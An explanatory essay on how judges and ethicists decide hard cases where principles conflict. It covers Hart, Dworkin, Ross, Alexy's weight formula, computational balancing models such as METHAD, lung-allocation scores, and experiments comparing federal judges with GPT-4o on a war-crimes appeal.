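# Which decisions AI can safely support when principles conflict

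## What separates an easy case from a hard one?

Judges, officials, doctors and ethics committees make decisions under norms such as statutes, professional codes and moral principles. AI systems now help them search case law, estimate risks, suggest outcomes and draft reasons, and an institution could technically let such a system settle a case alone. Whether that would be safe depends partly on the kind of decision. Some decisions apply a clear norm to known facts, while others require weighing conflicting principles, and lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about what this weighing involves.

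Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, a statute allows thirty days for an appeal and makes no exceptions, and the losing party files on day thirty-four. Nobody disputes the dates, so the appeal is out of time. In the second, the parents of a nine-year-old with leukaemia refuse a second course of chemotherapy. The doctors put the chance of a cure at 40 percent. The first course caused the child great pain, and the child does not want another. The hospital asks a court to authorise the treatment. The child's life counts in favour of treatment. The suffering, the child's wishes and the parents' authority over the child's upbringing count against it, and no norm determines how much weight each consideration should get.

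The late appeal is an easy case, because the facts are settled and an accepted norm plainly gives the answer. The chemotherapy case is hard, because the accepted norms give no single answer. A case is also hard when the norms do give one answer but a principle counts against it. Brian Bix, quoted in Pődör's *Easy Cases and Hard Cases*, instead calls a case hard when competent and thoughtful lawyers might reach different conclusions about it. Such disagreement is a useful sign, though a case that troubles one judge may look simple to a colleague. Effort is a worse guide. Pődör reports that the Hungarian scholar Mátyás Bencze puts cases that resemble mathematical puzzles in a separate class, which he calls "difficult". For example, a company's tax bill under forty cross-referring provisions may take a week to work out and still have one right answer.

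### Where rules run out

The best-known account of what separates easy cases from hard ones comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes.

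Hart argued that people can regulate conduct with general words only if those words have standard instances that nobody doubts. He called these instances the core of settled meaning, and the debatable cases around them the penumbra. Debatable cases share some features with the standard instances but lack others. Roller skates, for example, are a debatable case of a "vehicle" because they have wheels and carry a person but have no engine and weigh very little. More careful drafting cannot remove the penumbra altogether, because people keep inventing things that no drafter had in mind.

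A judge can decide a case in the core by deduction: the rule forbids vehicles, this car is a vehicle, so the rule forbids this car. In the penumbra, the second step is in dispute and the facts do not settle it. Somebody has to "take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word covers the case. Hart did not think such decisions were arbitrary. An argument that an aeroplane is not a vehicle for the purpose of this rule can be sound without being logically conclusive, and its soundness depends on some view of what the law ought to be. He pointed out that John Austin, the nineteenth-century jurist, had already described a "competition of opposite analogies", in which a case resembles in some ways those where courts have applied a rule and in other ways those where they have declined to apply it.

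In later work Hart called the judge's power in such cases a "limited law-creating discretion". According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he distinguished a court from a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer announces. His critic Lon Fuller doubted even the core. As Schauer (2008) summarizes him in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller insisted that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself.

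### The heir who poisoned his grandfather

A case can be hard even when the law's wording is clear, unlike in Hart's park example. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew attention to one such case, *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Francis Palmer had left small legacies to his two daughters and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Elmer, who was sixteen, poisoned his grandfather, knowing what the will contained and that Francis had shown some intention of changing it. The will was valid. The statute listed the only ways a person could alter or revoke a will, and murder by the beneficiary was not among them. The daughters sued and lost in the lower courts.

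Judge Earl, writing for the majority, admitted that the statutes, read literally, "give this property to the murderer", but he ruled against Elmer for two reasons. The first was the legislators' intention. Earl thought a judge should imagine asking the lawmaker whether he meant to cover such a case, and supply the answer a reasonable man would have given. The second was the common law maxim that no one may profit from his own wrong, which in Earl's view controls how all statutes and contracts operate.

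Judge Gray dissented. He conceded that the grandfather would presumably have changed the will if he had known of the plan, and that the daughters' position appealed to the conscience. But he thought "the rigid rules of law" bound the court. The legislature had prescribed exactly how people make and revoke wills. Judges who departed from those rules would in effect be writing a new will for a dead man and adding to the punishment Elmer had already received.

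Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, used the case to distinguish rules from principles. A rule applies in an all-or-nothing way. If a will needs three witnesses and this one has two, it is invalid, and nobody has anything left to weigh. A principle gives a reason for one side and can still lose. The principle about profiting from wrongdoing loses quite often. Someone who trespasses on a neighbour's land for long enough may acquire a right to cross it, and someone who breaks an employment contract to take a better-paid job may owe damages but usually keeps the new salary. Dworkin did not regard these as exceptions that a fuller statement of the principle would list. The principle stays valid after losing, and a judge must give it its due weight the next time. (The German theorist Robert Alexy later put this kind of weighing into a formula.)

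Dworkin argued that Hart had misdescribed what judges do. A sergeant ordered to take any five men on patrol can choose as he likes, but a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men has to use judgment, may well be unsure, and can get it wrong. Dworkin thought a judge in a hard case is like the second sergeant, because principles still bind the judge when no rule settles the case.

Hart replied in the postscript to the second edition of *The Concept of Law* (1994). He denied that any categorical line separates rules from principles. In *Riggs*, a rule about wills lost to a principle, which he argued could not happen if rules worked in an all-or-nothing way. He allowed that a legal system's tests of valid law can include principles, but he insisted that judges still exercise discretion, even when they extend the spirit of existing law by analogy. *The Challenge of Non-Lexical Determination*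 (Berman, 2021) restates the objection, arguing that Hart's model can accommodate the existence of legal principles but cannot explain how they operate.

The disagreement is unresolved, and it affects what one could ask of an AI system. If Hart is right, the law contains no answer in some cases, however much of it the system has absorbed, and whoever produces an answer is making law. If Dworkin is right, an answer exists and a machine might find it, perhaps more reliably than a judge, but it would be hard to check because competent lawyers disagree about which answer is correct. On either view nobody can deduce the result from the rules, which probably matters more in practice than the dispute.

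*Riggs* also shows that a hard case can become easy. Most American courts at first rejected the decision because they feared judicial overreach, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*. It is now a bedrock principle of New York law, so a grandson who poisons his grandfather for a legacy is an easy case there today. New hard cases then arise when the facts differ somewhat from those of settled cases. In *Matter of Edwards*, a man criminally responsible for his mother-in-law's death stood to receive her estate indirectly, through his wife, who had since died. An appeal court extended the principle to stop him, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014).

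### Conflicting duties in ethics

Moral philosophy has an older, close counterpart to Dworkin's principles. Suppose that someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and, on the way, could help the victims of a serious accident. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, took it as plain that the person should stop to help, and wanted to explain why without denying that the promise still counted. He argued that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty. The fact that an act keeps a promise counts in its favour, and would make the act a duty proper if nothing else about it mattered morally. The accident also creates a duty to relieve distress, which is, in those circumstances, "more of a duty".

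Ross listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, without claiming the list was complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five of them as basic, leaving out justice and self-improvement. Ross thought the duty not to harm was more stringent than the duty to do good, and that keeping a promise normally comes before benefiting someone else, unless the benefit is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. These rough rankings give a court little help with the chemotherapy case, where the same treatment hurts the child and may save the child's life.

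Ross's rivals held theories that eliminate such conflicts. As Ross read him, Kant held that duties such as keeping promises allow no exception for relieving distress, so the promise must be kept. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall recognised only one duty, to produce the most good, so the decision depends on an estimate of consequences. Ross replied to Moore and Rashdall that if he could do exactly as much good by keeping a promise as by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to keep the promise. The promise must therefore carry some weight of its own.

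Ross was as sure of the general duties as of the axioms of arithmetic, but he was not sure about particular decisions. Someone who has studied the situation as fully as possible still has only a "considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing, and takes a moral risk by acting on it. Even if we knew exactly how far an act would benefit some people and harm others, there would be "no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that it is right on the whole. Ross compared this to judging a poem, where nobody derives the overall verdict from a list of beauties and defects. He did believe that one act really is the right one, and that reflection makes people more likely to choose it. In this he is closer to Dworkin than to Hart.

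Philosophers paid Ross's theory little respect in the later twentieth century. It is now a serious contender again, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, but so is its utilitarian rival. If Moore was right that a conflict of duties is really ignorance about consequences, better forecasts would gradually resolve it, but if Ross was right, a conflict can remain however good the forecasts are.

### Why cases are hard, and when information helps

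A case can be hard because the facts are disputed, the wording is vague, the law has a gap, principles conflict, or a clear rule produces an unjust result. More information can fully resolve only disputes about facts.

Chiassoni (2022), in *Legal Gaps*, calls ignorance of the facts a gap of knowledge. For example, a judge may not know whether an appeal reached the court on day thirty or day thirty-four, which a postmark or a server log would settle. Where no such evidence exists, the judge must still decide, and presumptions and rules on the burden of proof determine who loses. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, warn that an AI system that decided on weak evidence without applying these rules correctly would bypass a cornerstone of fair procedure. They also note that training a large language model (an AI system that learns from text and answers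 in words) on more legal text does not help it establish whether a person was in a particular place.

Vague words cause trouble even when everyone knows what happened. Chiassoni imagines a norm about "sacrilegious contracts" and two men, Tim and Tom, who made a deal on a Sunday. More detail about the deal will not show whether it was sacrilegious, so somebody has to make the concept more precise. Information about the rule can reduce the doubt. If a council banned vehicles from a park to keep out exhaust fumes, roller skates are much less likely to count as vehicles. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) raises a difficulty for the distinction between ignorance of facts and vagueness of concepts. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, the Argentine theorists who made the distinction, regarded vagueness itself as a kind of ignorance, which seems to make the distinction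 pointless. It is still useful in practice, though, because no investigation of Tim and Tom would remove the ignorance that comes from vagueness.

A gap exists when the law has no norm for the case. According to Chiassoni, the Italian theorist Norberto Bobbio thought this description incomplete, because a judge facing a gap usually has two ways to fill it, with opposite results. The judge can extend a similar rule by analogy, or infer from the legislature's silence that the rule applies only to the cases its words cover. A thorough search may turn up the norm in a statute that nobody had checked, but it cannot fill a real gap. Pődör notes that under the Swiss Civil Code, a judge who finds neither rule nor custom should act as a legislator.

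When principles conflict, more information often narrows the problem and occasionally resolves it. A gentler drug with the same prospects might satisfy the parents, the child and the doctors. A more accurate prognosis would strengthen or weaken the argument for treatment. But if no gentler drug exists and everyone accepts the figure of 40 percent, the court still has to decide whether that chance justifies the pain and overriding the parents, and more medical evidence will not settle that question. Some philosophers go further and hold that in certain choices neither option is better and the two are not equal either, a relation Ruth Chang calls parity.

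*Riggs* is the standard example of a clear rule with an unjust result. Civil lawyers call this an axiological gap, meaning that the law has a norm for the case but the person applying it finds that norm unacceptable. The judges in *Riggs* split even though the facts were complete. Earl remarked that the murder trial and the civil action had both established them, with the same result. More information can also create this sort of hardness. If the court's own clerk had told the party in the late appeal, in writing, that the deadline was day thirty-five, a principle of fairness would count against the plain answer. An AI system that received only the two dates would still give the plain answer, which would be correct under the rule.

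### From finding the law to deciding the case

The risk also depends on what the AI system does. Linna and Linna discuss AI-assisted and automated decisions, but assistance can take many forms, so it helps to separate five steps of involvement.

| Step | What the AI system supplies | Late appeal | Refused chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Relevant law, facts and earlier cases | The statute and the filing date | Rulings on parents who refused treatment; medical studies |
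| Predict | An estimate of something unknown | The chance that the court will dismiss the appeal | The chance of a cure |
| Recommend | A proposed outcome | Dismiss | Authorise the treatment |
| Draft | The written reasons | A standard order | A judgment on why the child's life outweighs the objections |
| Decide | An outcome that stands | Automatic dismissal | A treatment order that no judge has considered |

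Finding, predicting, recommending and drafting are decision support as long as a person makes the decision. Deciding is delegation, and whether delegation has occurred depends on what people do in practice. If a clerk signs every proposed dismissal without opening the file, the AI system's output decides those cases despite the signature. Later steps are not always more dangerous than earlier ones. A search that omits the one ruling in the parents' favour can bias a case against them without recommending anything. Drafting deserves more caution than it might seem to, because in a hard case the reasons are most of the decision. Earl and Gray agreed on what Elmer had done and what the statute literally provided, but disagreed over the reasons.

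AI support is safe when serious errors are rare, people can notice and correct them, and someone remains answerable to the person affected. A system can meet some of these conditions and not others. One that wrongly rejects one timely appeal in ten thousand makes few errors, but if its notices give no reasons, the person rejected may never discover the mistake. With the late appeal, anyone with a calendar can check the output. With the chemotherapy order, two careful judges may disagree about whether the output was an error at all, so nobody can produce an agreed error rate. Answerability therefore matters more there, and someone must explain the decision to the family and be able to defend it.

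What AI can safely support therefore depends on both the kind of case and how much the AI is involved. A policy that considers only one of these will go wrong. Letting AI handle the easy cases overlooks the clerk's letter, while letting it assist but never decide gives the same permission to a search for precedents and to a finished judgment awaiting a signature. Linna and Linna recommend using existing technology for simple cases now and extending it to complex adjudication as methods improve. They based this recommendation on an analysis of what legal reasoning requires and did not test any system, so it leaves open how well AI systems or judges perform in either kind of case.

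## How are conflicting principles weighed, and can the weighing be computed?

Ross thought nobody could derive a verdict from a list of competing duties, however well they knew the facts. Constitutional courts still have to reach verdicts and give reasons that the losing side can examine. Many use the proportionality test, which the German Federal Constitutional Court developed from the late 1950s. The test splits a conflict into smaller questions, and an AI system could help answer some of them.

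### The proportionality test

The test applies when a law or an official decision restricts a right to achieve something else. The court first asks whether that aim is legitimate, which allows aims such as protecting consumers but rules out silencing a political opponent. Alexy sets out the three steps that follow in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, with examples from the German court.

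The next step, suitability, is to check whether the measure advances its aim at all. A German law required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting examination. The court found the law unconstitutional because the examination did nothing to promote the proper practice of falconry, and so restricted falconers' freedom without any benefit. Few laws fail this step, because most advance their aim at least a little.

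The court then asks whether the measure is necessary, meaning that no other measure would work equally well and restrict the right less. Germany had banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. Requiring a label would have protected shoppers just as well, so the ban failed this test.

Alexy points out that suitability and necessity only remove avoidable losses, since one principle gains and the other loses nothing. Both steps depend largely on facts and on thinking of alternatives, and AI search and prediction could help a good deal with these. An AI system could have helped the court, without weighing anything, by finding a country with a labelling rule and figures on how well the rule worked. In the chemotherapy case, a gentler drug with the same prospects would settle the matter at this stage.

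If no such alternative exists, one principle must be compromised, and the court moves to the final step, balancing. Under Alexy's "Law of Balancing", the more a measure interferes with one principle, the more important satisfying the other must be. In some cases the result is obvious. For example, the German court considered compulsory health warnings on tobacco clearly justified, because they interfere only lightly with producers' freedom to pursue their trade and the health risks of smoking are serious.

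### Alexy's weight formula

Two prominent German critics doubted that balancing was rational. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that no rational standards exist for it, so that courts weigh either arbitrarily or by unreflective habit. The constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink thought it came down to subjective evaluation. Alexy replied in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) with a formula meant to show which judgments a court makes when it balances and how they fit together:

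$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i \cdot R_i}{I_j \cdot W_j \cdot R_j}$$

The result, $W_{i,j}$, is the weight of principle $i$ relative to principle $j$ in the case at hand. $I_i$ is the intensity of the interference with principle $i$. $W_i$ is its abstract weight, meaning its importance apart from any particular case (the right to life, for example, has more than the general freedom to act as one likes). $R_i$ is the reliability of the factual premises, or how sure the court can be that the interference would happen. The lower line contains the same three quantities for principle $j$, where the interference is the one that protecting principle $i$ would cause. Principle $i$ prevails if the result is greater than 1, and principle $j$ prevails if it is less than 1.

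Alexy grades interferences as light, moderate or serious and assigns them the values 1, 2 and 4. Because each value is double the last, a right's weight rises faster as the interference with it becomes more serious. Alexy offers this to answer critics who feared that balancing would weaken constitutional rights. He also grades the reliability of the premises, using 1 when they are certain, one half when they are plausible and one quarter when they are merely not evidently false.

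Alexy's main example is a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later edition, a "cripple". A regional court ordered the magazine to pay the officer 12,000 marks. The magazine complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which had to weigh freedom of expression against the officer's right to protection of his personality. Alexy grades the intensities in words, which his scale converts to numbers. He introduces no difference in abstract weight or reliability, so only the intensities affect the result.

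The Constitutional Court considered the award of damages a serious interference with freedom of expression, because it could make the magazine's staff more timid in future, so the numerator is 4. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke in which the magazine invented surnames at birth for several people, including the federal president, whom it called a "born Citizen". In that context, the insult interfered moderately, or perhaps only lightly, with the officer's right, so the denominator is 2 or 1. The quotient is therefore 2 or 4. Freedom of expression prevails either way, so damages for this phrase were unconstitutional.

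The Constitutional Court, by contrast, found the word "cripple" humiliating and disrespectful to a severely disabled man, and so a serious interference. The quotient is 4/4 = 1, which Alexy calls a stalemate. On his account, a stalemate permits either decision, so the regional court could have awarded or refused damages. It awarded them, and the Constitutional Court saw "no flaw" in that part of its balancing.

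Alexy considers stalemates valuable because they leave room for discretion, especially for legislatures. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* recounts that the constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde had objected that reviewing statutes for proportionality takes the central role away from the democratic process. If many conflicts end in a stalemate, with a result of 1, elected politicians keep a good deal of freedom.

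How many cases end in a tie depends partly on the scale. Alexy thought that calling the officer a "cripple" might be worse than serious, because it attacked his dignity. If the scale had a fourth grade for such insults, worth 8, the quotient would be 4/8, and the constitution would require damages instead of merely permitting them. A quotient of 1 also need not mean that the two principles are exactly equal, since some philosophers hold that certain values have no common measure (incommensurability).

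### What the formula leaves to judgment

The main objection to the formula is that its numbers record a judgment somebody has already made. The chemotherapy case shows how much the result depends on that judgment. Suppose a court weighs the child's life against the child's bodily integrity and leaves the parents aside. Refusing treatment would seriously interfere with life (4), which has a high abstract weight (4), but with a 40 percent chance of cure it is only plausible that treatment would save the child (½). The product is 8. Treatment would seriously interfere with bodily integrity (4), which has a moderate abstract weight (2), and the pain is certain (1). The product is again 8, so the quotient is 1 and the court may decide either way.

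If the court grades the pain as moderate instead of serious, the quotient becomes 2 and the court must authorise treatment. If it keeps the pain as serious but grades the hope of a cure as only "not evidently false", the quotient becomes ½ and it must refuse. Each result comes from moving one grade by one step, and sensible judges could easily differ by that much. The difficulty lies entirely in choosing the grades, since the arithmetic is trivial.

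Deciding whether "cripple" is humiliating requires moral reasoning, and *Total Freedom*, a critique of proportionality, stresses Alexy's concession that moral arguments are indispensable for applying the formula. He thinks that objecting to the formula on this ground misunderstands its purpose. Each number represents a proposition, such as "the interference with freedom of expression is serious", which the court has to justify by argument. He compares this with ordinary deduction from a rule. Given that killing a sleeping person is murder, logic can show that the killer must go to prison for life. Lawyers do not consider deduction useless just because logic cannot establish that premise.

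This seems a good defence of the formula as a way to set out reasons. The formula makes a court state separately how bad the interference is and how sure it is of the facts, and prevents it from justifying a serious interference by a slight benefit. It is much less useful as a method for reaching decisions. The comparison with deduction is also limited, because people disagree about the premises in hard cases, unlike in easy ones.

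The choice of numbers for the three grades can also change the result. *On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on an article by the lawyer Niels Petersen, discusses whether the grades form an ordinal scale, which only ranks things, or a cardinal scale, which also measures the distances between them. In the *Titanic* case, which compares 4 with 2, any other rising numbers would give the same winner. The distances matter once the formula multiplies the grades. A serious interference on plausible premises scores 4 × ½ = 2, which ties with a moderate interference on certain premises. If the grades were worth 1, 2 and 3, the same serious interference would score 1.5 and lose. No legal material establishes which set of numbers is correct.

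### Specifying norms and judging case by case

Some philosophers doubt that weighing is the right description. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an article on AI in medicine, says that "weight" and "balance" are metaphors that reveal nothing about the kind of reasoning a doctor needs. It argues for integrating principles with one another instead.

The American philosopher Henry Richardson developed an influential alternative in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). He proposed that when two norms conflict, people should make at least one more specific by adding clauses about who may do what, to whom, when and for what purpose. The norm "respect parents' decisions about their child's medical care" might become "respect those decisions unless refusing treatment would deprive the child of a good chance of survival". The narrower norm no longer conflicts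 with the duty to save life. A specification is justified if it makes the whole set of norms a person accepts more coherent, so anyone who proposes one has to show how it fits with the other norms in that set.

The history of *Riggs v. Palmer* largely fits this description. The court began with a broad principle against profiting from wrongdoing, and New York law now contains the specific norm that a killer cannot inherit from the victim. Specification is attractive for AI because it produces a public norm that a system can apply to later cases and whose wording people can criticise. But somebody has to choose among the possible specifications. If one draft defines a "good chance" as 30 percent and another as 60, only the first covers the child with leukaemia, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose between them without deciding how much a chance of life is worth.

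Particularists, of whom the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best known, go further and hold that a consideration has no fixed weight. What counts for an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In Dancy's example, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason if you had stolen the book from a library. Ross would have said that the duty to return it still exists and that another duty outweighs it. Similarly, the child's wish to stop chemotherapy normally counts against treatment, but it would count for much less if a relative had falsely told the child that the first course had achieved nothing.

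If particularists are right, no table of weights can be correct for all cases. A model could still do well on cases that resemble one another, and it could let the weight of one feature depend on others, but it cannot account for features that nobody thought to include.

### Three computational models

Researchers have nonetheless built systems that calculate a balance. *Tipping the Scales* (Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues, 2025) uses an example based on a dispute in Kraków. In 2016 the regional parliament banned coal and wood heating in the city because of severe smog. Owners of coal stoves complained that the ban violated their property rights and treated them unequally. The parliament defended the ban on health and environmental grounds, and the courts eventually upheld it.

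The model takes two sets of numbers between 0 and 1. One set gives the minimum degree to which each principle must be satisfied, and the other measures how far each possible regulation satisfies each principle.

| Principle | Minimum | No limits on stoves | Ban | Compulsory filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private property | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Equal rights | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Health | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
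| Environment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The calculation has two stages. The first discards any option that falls below a minimum, which eliminates unlimited stoves. The second takes the amount by which each remaining option exceeds each minimum, adds 0.01, takes the logarithm and averages the results. Logarithms reward small gains for a principle that barely meets its minimum more than equal gains for one that is already well satisfied, so the model favours options that spread the benefits. The average is about −0.73 for the ban and −1.08 for filters, so the ban wins. (The paper prints −0.98 and −1.44, because it divides by three although there are four principles, but the order is the same.)

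Araszkiewicz and colleagues chose these numbers themselves as illustrations. They suggest that expert lawyers could declare the minimums in advance, or that researchers could infer them from past judgments. Raising the minimum for private property from 0.6 to 0.75 would make the ban fail at the first stage and leave compulsory filters as the only option. They present the numbers as one set compatible with the outcome, not as true values, which makes the assumptions visible and lets others change them. Since the outcome was already known, the example shows that the model can represent the decision but does not test whether the model could have reached it.

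The Kraków model combines ideas from both sides of a dispute about proportionality. The German lawyer Ralf Poscher had suggested that constitutional rights might guarantee a minimum position instead of requiring a balance. Alexy objected that a minimum alone would permit a serious infringement for a trivial reason, as long as the minimum remained intact. The model applies the minimum first and then the balance.

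*Towards a simple mathematical model for the legal concept of balancing* (Zufall, Kimura and Peng, 2022) derives its weights from a lawyer's answers. The model concerns European disputes between privacy and public access to information, such as requests to remove search results about a person. Its inputs are how well known the person is, how private the information is, and how many years have passed. One fully qualified German lawyer scored 150 combinations of these inputs from 0 (privacy prevails) to 1 (access prevails), following European case law as closely as possible. For example, the lawyer gave a head of state's health data 0.4 even when the information was new, so it stayed protected.

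The researchers then used least squares, a standard statistical method, to fit a curve to the lawyer's answers. The curve includes a term that multiplies the person's prominence by how public the information is, so prominence counts for more when the information is more public. That allows for some of the dependence on context that Dancy had in mind. When the researchers left out each combination in turn and predicted it from the others, the average error was 0.073.

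They also tested the model on a real judgment. The former managing director of a regional association wanted a search engine to remove reports about the association's financial trouble and his sick leave. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against him. The researchers entered 0.6 for his prominence, 0.82 for the public character of the information and six years for the time. The model returned 0.513, which is above the threshold of 0.5 and matches the court's decision.

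But the agreement is fragile. The margin of 0.013 is much smaller than the model's average error. The researchers also rated a regional manager as better known than the mayor of Paris, who scores 0.5 for prominence on their scale. If the manager also gets 0.5, their formula gives about 0.47 and privacy wins. The calculation is exact and repeatable, but in a close case the answer depends on who chose the inputs. This example suggests why Alexy had concluded that lawyers cannot work with a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

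*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents the third system, METHAD, a clinical ethics prototype that advises whether to carry out a medical treatment. It uses three of the four principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The team left out the fourth, justice, because people disagree too much about how to distribute medical resources fairly, so METHAD's advice covers only what is right for the individual patient.

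The user enters 20 facts about the case, including the expected gain in length and quality of life, the risks, the patient's capacity to decide and any advance directive. These feed into a network of 54 connections and 21 nodes, some of which represent the principles. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of their connections, adds them up and passes on the result. This repeats until the values settle, and a final node gives a number from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

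Ethicists on the team advised on which nodes to connect, and a program found the weights. It started with random guesses, kept those whose results came closest to the recommended answers, combined and altered them, and repeated. The answers came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a collection gave none, the team's ethicists said what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. METHAD therefore learned to imitate ethicists, and its makers do not claim that the committees' decisions are objectively correct.

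METHAD agreed with the recommended answer in 92 percent of the training cases and 75 percent of those it had not seen. A drop is normal when a system learns 54 weights from so few cases. On the unseen cases, agreement was 92 percent where patients had refused treatment, 60 percent for requests for futile treatment and 27 percent for mental health, though that category had just three cases. In one example that closely resembles the chemotherapy case, parents want to stop treating a ten-year-old with leukaemia because of the severe side effects. METHAD favoured continuing, as the ethicists did, but that child's prognosis was very promising, which makes the decision much easier than one with a 40 percent chance of cure.

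An early version of METHAD leaned much too far towards treating competent patients who had refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. Most ethicists agree that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient dies. The system had learned from its training cases that large benefits and small risks favour treatment, but it had not learned firmly enough that a refusal can override them. The team reduced the problem by adding cases in which autonomy was decisive, which they could do because they already knew the right answer. Where ethicists disagree, nobody could have said whether the weights needed correcting. Meier and colleagues do not intend METHAD to work unsupervised in the foreseeable future.

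### Weights chosen by a public process

In all three models a handful of experts supplied the numbers or the answers behind them. Organ allocation in the United States works differently. When donor lungs become available, a computer ranks the compatible patients by a score, and the ranking decides who receives the first offer. Under the weights adopted in March 2023, a patient can receive up to 100 points:

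- 25 for the risk of dying soon without a transplant
- 25 for the chance of surviving for five years after one
- 20 for being under 18
- 15 for biological disadvantages that make a match harder to find, divided equally between blood type, height and immune sensitivity
- 10 for how efficiently the lungs can reach the patient
- 5 for having donated an organ while alive

These numbers reflect moral choices. The previous score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant, while the current one weights them equally. An adult ranks above a child only if the adult leads by more than 20 points on everything else, and no medical study could show that 20 is the right figure. To choose the weights, the national transplant network asked patients, donor families and professionals to compare the competing goals in pairs, and had researchers simulate the effects of different weights. It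 then published a proposal for comment and put it to a board vote.

The computer then adds up the points in the same way for everyone, without deciding afresh how much youth or urgency should count. People can check the sum, and they can argue about the weights without accusing anyone of favouring a particular patient. The network can also correct mistakes. Under the new score, patients with blood type O received fewer transplants than expected, and within seven months the network changed how it awards points for blood type.

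This works for lungs partly because the choice recurs in nearly the same form thousands of times a year, with features that hospitals can measure. Courts see far fewer disputes over refused chemotherapy, and the facts that matter differ from family to family. Even with lungs, some critics object to any weights fixed before anyone has looked at the patient. The system partly addresses this objection by letting doctors ask a review board of transplant specialists for an exception when they think the score misrepresents a patient's condition. Surgeons can also decline any organ offered through the ranking.

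## How do judges and AI systems perform when the rule is clear?

A computer can add up lung-allocation points without error because people have already decided what counts and by how much. In many court cases the rule is also already settled, so both judges and AI systems ought to do well. Two experiments tested this with US federal judges and were later repeated with language models. The models followed the law more closely than the judges did, though the difference was smaller than in the headline figures.

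### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed crimes against civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting them. The appeal depended on whether the law required his help to have been "specifically directed" at the crimes.

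The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier tribunal decision that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction. The others received one that did, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the war's violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's later conduct had no obvious bearing on his guilt.

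The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The judges upheld the conviction in 14 of 15 cases with the unsympathetic defendant and 9 of 16 with the sympathetic one, and none of them mentioned his character in their reasons. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 91 students at elite US law schools, who were influenced by the precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant. Lawyers call the students' approach formalism, meaning that they decided by legal materials alone, and the judges' approach realism.

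Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's leading model when they began. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. It decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

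| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o differed sharply from the judges only in the first row, by 60 percentage points. The gaps in the other three rows are 4, 3 and 16 points, and none is statistically significant. Most of the contrast therefore comes from ten judges, six of whom went against the precedent and reversed a sympathetic man's conviction.

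Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, which seems too generous. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favoured conviction, but also in 38 of 50 when the precedent favoured reversal, so the precedent had only a limited effect. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards upholding lower courts because appeal courts mostly do so. The precedent was persuasive and not binding, so decisions against it were not legal errors, and the experiment cannot show how reliably a model applies a rule that it has to follow. GPT-4o was not very consistent either. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 of the decisions changed.

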